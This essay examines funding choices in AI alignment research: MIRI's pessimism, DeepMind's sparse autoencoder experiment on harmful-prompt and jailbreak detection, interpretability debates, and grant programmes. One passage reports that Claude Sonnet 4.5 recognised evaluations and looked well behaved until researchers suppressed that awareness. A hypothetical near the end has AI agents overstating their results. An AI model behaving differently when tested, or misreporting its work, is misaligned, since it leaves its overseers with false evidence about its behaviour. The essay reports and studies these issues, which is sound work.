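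One reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the central problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought light travelled through, until Einstein's new concepts made it unnecessary. If everyone in a field starts from the same mistake, their failures are little evidence of whether somebody else could succeed. This is a good reason to fund people with different starting points, but a weaker reply to MIRI's point about time, because someone has to find the new idea, and engineers have to make it work, before the AI arrives.

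Another reader thought MIRI was overconfident about how hard alignment is. This reader put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50% and considered that more than enough to justify a pause. If so, MIRI was taking an unnecessary risk by tying its campaign to a much gloomier forecast. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that apparent progress on alignment could then discredit MIRI's other warnings.

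Some readers also complained that MIRI had demoralised young researchers who might have solved the problem. Another reader replied that MIRI should do what it believes will work rather than pretend to have hope to keep others motivated. But the complaint has some merit, because a prominent group's pessimism can keep people out of the field.

At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research, though it now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research.

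### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a much narrower decision in 2025, after running an experiment. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside an AI model. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model packs many concepts into the same numbers. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) called this problem superposition and made solving it the foundation of Anthropic's research programme.

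A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns from a very large collection. They hoped each pattern would match a concept a person could recognise, such as deception. Much of the field worked on the method in 2023 and 2024.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would later help with hard safety problems, they should already be useful for something. They tested this on detecting harmful requests from users. The standard method is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's list by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds the results. The team compared this with probes that could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's patterns.

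The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 new ones from different collections, including "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting a model to misbehave) that were absent from the training set. They expected the autoencoder to do better on the new prompts, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of its training examples.

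The opposite happened. The ordinary linear probe scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single pattern could not fit the training examples well, and those that used about 20 fitted them but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to lose relevant information, since a linear probe trained on its version of the numbers did worse than one trained on the originals.

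The autoencoder's one benefit was revealing that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also catch problems of this kind.

The team acknowledged that a single failed test would be a poor reason to drop a method. It could not tell whether its autoencoders were badly trained or whether "harmful intent" was the wrong sort of concept for them. It gave more weight to the pattern across several groups, which had found disappointing results on three other kinds of task. A method that beat the simple alternatives on half of all tasks would lose four unrelated tests in a row 6% of the time, and one that beat them on a third of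 tasks would do so 20% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence against a breakthrough but much weaker evidence against a method that is sometimes useful.

The team drew roughly that conclusion. It gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, kept them as a tool, and suggested that the field had overinvested in them. The decision was about marginal spending, and the main reason for it was that a method that needed fewer resources did the same job better.

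Later work mostly supports the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had been measuring progress by how well an autoencoder reproduced its input, and a design could score well on that while missing nearly all the features they wanted to find. However, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the bad results come from looking for concepts people already know about, and that sparse autoencoders are much better at finding ones nobody thought to look for.

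### Practical and ambitious interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, admits that the team learned little about its main question during its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders, because it was improving technical scores that nobody knew how to interpret. More broadly, the team now wants researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a version they can test on current models, and try the simplest methods first. It allows for curiosity-driven research, but aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a practical test of whatever turned up.

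Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour. The measured rate had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. By comparing just two prompts, researchers found a pattern of numbers inside the model associated with suspecting a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model was running, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

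One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, or planned to deliver them within ten years. If researchers work only on what they can justify beforehand, they may never attempt the discoveries that matter most. Another reader answered that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people in the field think such steps can greatly reduce the risk from AI. The two disagree partly about whether safety depends on one deep discovery, which many small improvements may all miss, or on fixing many separate faults, where each repair helps.

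In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the original goal of fully understanding networks. He compares practical methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may fail as soon as something changes, and future AI will probably differ a lot from today's. A researcher who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it's about to stop working.

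Gao's team has also made some progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But it does this by training new models that are easier to understand, and it has not shown that the technique works on existing models, let alone the largest ones.

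Gao conceded that full understanding may be impossible, but said research is about "big bets with big payoffs". A sceptical reader replied that no person could hold everything a large model has learned in their head, and that a huge payoff is no reason to attempt something that probably can't be done. That is a fair objection to the slogan, but Gao's argument about future models is better because it gives a reason to expect simple tools to fail just when people need them most. The sceptic agreed that this kind of work should continue alongside the practical kind. Gao stressed that he was speaking for himself and not his team, but other readers were pleased that OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be trying different approaches.

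Anthropic has kept investing in interpretability too. Its chief executive, Amodei, compares the goal to an MRI scanner for AI models and says recent breakthroughs give it "a real chance of success". The start-up Goodfire is committed to the ambitious version of this research, and its *On Optimism for Interpretability* treats timing as the main uncertainty. Both companies have an interest in sounding hopeful about their own research. Anthropic is also hedging with practical work, including the quick fix on Sonnet 4.5 that DeepMind admired.

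### Promises from companies and governments

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over those four years.

OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 computing power, which is less than the fifth of all its computing power that many people remember. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount, running for four years, would be about 5% of the four-year total and 2.5% of the last year's. If the promise meant a fifth of one year's supply spread over four years, it would be just over 1% of the same total.

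The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

Leike's complaint was about priorities: the team was competing for chips with products that brought in money. None of this looks like a judgement that the research would fail, and it is little evidence of whether the team could have solved the problem in four years with the resources it had been promised. The episode suggests that a funder should be wary of pledges that depend on a company's goodwill once the chips become valuable for something else.

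Britain has tried spreading money more widely through the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute, a government body, launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has since grown to £27 million and received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers chose 60. OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and that it wants to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading companies.

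The winners include economists who study incentives, physicists with a more predictable way to train models, and a non-profit designing an AI to judge evidence without pursuing goals of its own. Most of these projects probably won't solve much by themselves. But they start from different assumptions, so one failure shouldn't make the others look much less likely to work. MIRI's critic had asked for something close to this. However, the institute scored applications for feasibility, which could have counted against the strangest ideas.

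The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's public funder of high-risk research, backs the Alignment Project and set up its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to use mathematical proofs to guarantee that an AI system stays within set limits. The hard part is describing the system's surroundings accurately. Researchers might prove that an AI running a power grid will never overload a line, but the proof applies to the real grid only if their mathematical model of it is accurate.

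The largest grant is the $160 million that Coefficient Giving awarded to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and careful experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. This is staged funding of a sort, which protects the funder from paying for staff whom Resolution can't find but doesn't test whether the research is going well. Resolution could therefore receive the full amount while making no progress on alignment.

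Resolution says it will treat learning why alignment is hard as a useful result. That makes it more likely to produce something valuable, and a clear negative result could strengthen the case for a halt. Such a result would be more useful if Resolution said in advance what it would look like.

The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient approved another grant, of $10 million, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute 12 days after it first discussed the idea. In 2016, it had asked outside academics to review MIRI's research before giving MIRI $500,000. Faster decisions leave less time to find out whether a project is likely to work, which is reasonable only if delay would do significant harm.

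### Research with a deadline

Coefficient Giving thinks delay is very harmful, because AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years. With a deadline like that, the case for funding research that will probably fail depends on the chance that it succeeds before it's needed, which can be much lower than the chance that it ever succeeds.

Suppose project A takes two years and has a 5% chance of success, project B takes ten years and has a 20% chance, and powerful AI will arrive in 3, 8 or 15 years. B can finish in time only if AI takes 15 years to arrive. If the chances of the three arrival times are 20%, 30% and 50%, B has a 10% chance of succeeding in time, twice A's chance. If they are 60%, 20% and 20%, B's chance falls to 4%, slightly below A's 5%.

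Quick results can also go out of date. If A's findings apply only to models built in the next few years, they help only if powerful AI arrives in year 3. In the second case, this lowers A's chance of being useful from 5% to 3%, which puts B ahead again. This is essentially Gao's argument for seeking knowledge that applies beyond current models.

The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to work that would help if powerful AI arrives in two to five. It says those early scenarios are the most important to influence. This is plausible, because governments and other researchers would have had less time to prepare, so each useful result may matter more. But a new student can't become an experienced researcher in two years, however much money is available. Favoring work for early scenarios therefore makes more sense for an existing team choosing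 its next project than for a funder trying to build a field. The team would want quick feedback even if powerful AI were 20 years away, because it thinks research without feedback tends to drift.

Some early work is worth more than its immediate results because it makes every later system safer, as in Gan's model. It can also train people, rule out bad approaches and produce tests that others use for years. Coefficient argues that money today is worth more to organisations than the same money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It also expects other donors to bring much more money soon and wants groups to be able to use it well.

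MIRI and Coefficient both came to expect powerful AI soon, but MIRI decided there was too little time for alignment research to work and turned to policy, while Coefficient decided to fund research faster. A short deadline makes research less likely to succeed in time but also makes waiting more harmful, and the deadline alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. MIRI also had to choose where to concentrate its small staff, whereas Coefficient can pay for both research and policy, and says staff time is its scarcest resource.

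Both could still agree that a ten-year project with no results until its tenth year is a poor choice if AI will probably arrive in three years, unless AI could finish the project sooner.

### Whether AI agents make long shots cheaper

Resolution's plan rests on the argument that the best AI systems can now make real progress in theoretical research, so a small organisation could use them to do years' worth of alignment theory much faster. If AI cut the cost of trying an idea to a tenth without changing its chance of success, the chance needed to break even would also fall to a tenth, and many rejected ideas would become worth trying.

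A research project is a long series of tasks, though. An agent that succeeds at half of its tasks has about a 3% chance of completing five in a row without help, if the tasks are equally hard and its failures are unrelated. A researcher who catches the agent's mistakes can greatly improve those odds, but the project then still needs the researcher's time.

The agents may not be cheap either. A researcher who costs $400,000 a year and uses another $600,000 of AI would have to try more than two and a half times as many new ideas as they would without AI to lower the cost of each attempt.

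Agents may also be better at carrying out a plan than at coming up with one. If so, they help most with long shots where someone already has the idea but testing it takes a lot of routine work.

If agents overstate their results, the cost of checking them could cancel much of the saving. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas at $1,000 each, and ten of the ideas work. The agents report success for nine of those ten and for a tenth of the failures, so people receive 108 claims, of which 99 are false. If checking a claim costs $50,000, the trials and checks together cost $6.4 million, or about $710,000 per real discovery. If people tried the same ideas at $100,000 each, the cost would be $10 million per discovery. But if only one idea in a thousand works when agents try it, the agents' cost rises to about $6.7 million per discovery, removing most of the saving.

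In this example, making checks cheap would help more than making attempts cheap. If each check cost $1,000, the first case would cost about $120,000 per discovery. This is a good argument for Resolution's emphasis on theory, since a computer can check a formal proof for very little money. But a computer can't check whether the theorem describes a real AI system, and alignment researchers disagree more about that than about the proofs.

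Companies can use the same agents to make AI more capable. If the agents double the speed of both kinds of research, a safety project that would have taken ten years takes five, but AI that would have arrived in six years may arrive in three. The project still finishes after the AI arrives, by two years instead of four. Agents improve the odds of finishing in time only if they speed up safety research more than everything else, or if people use some of the time they save to slow down.
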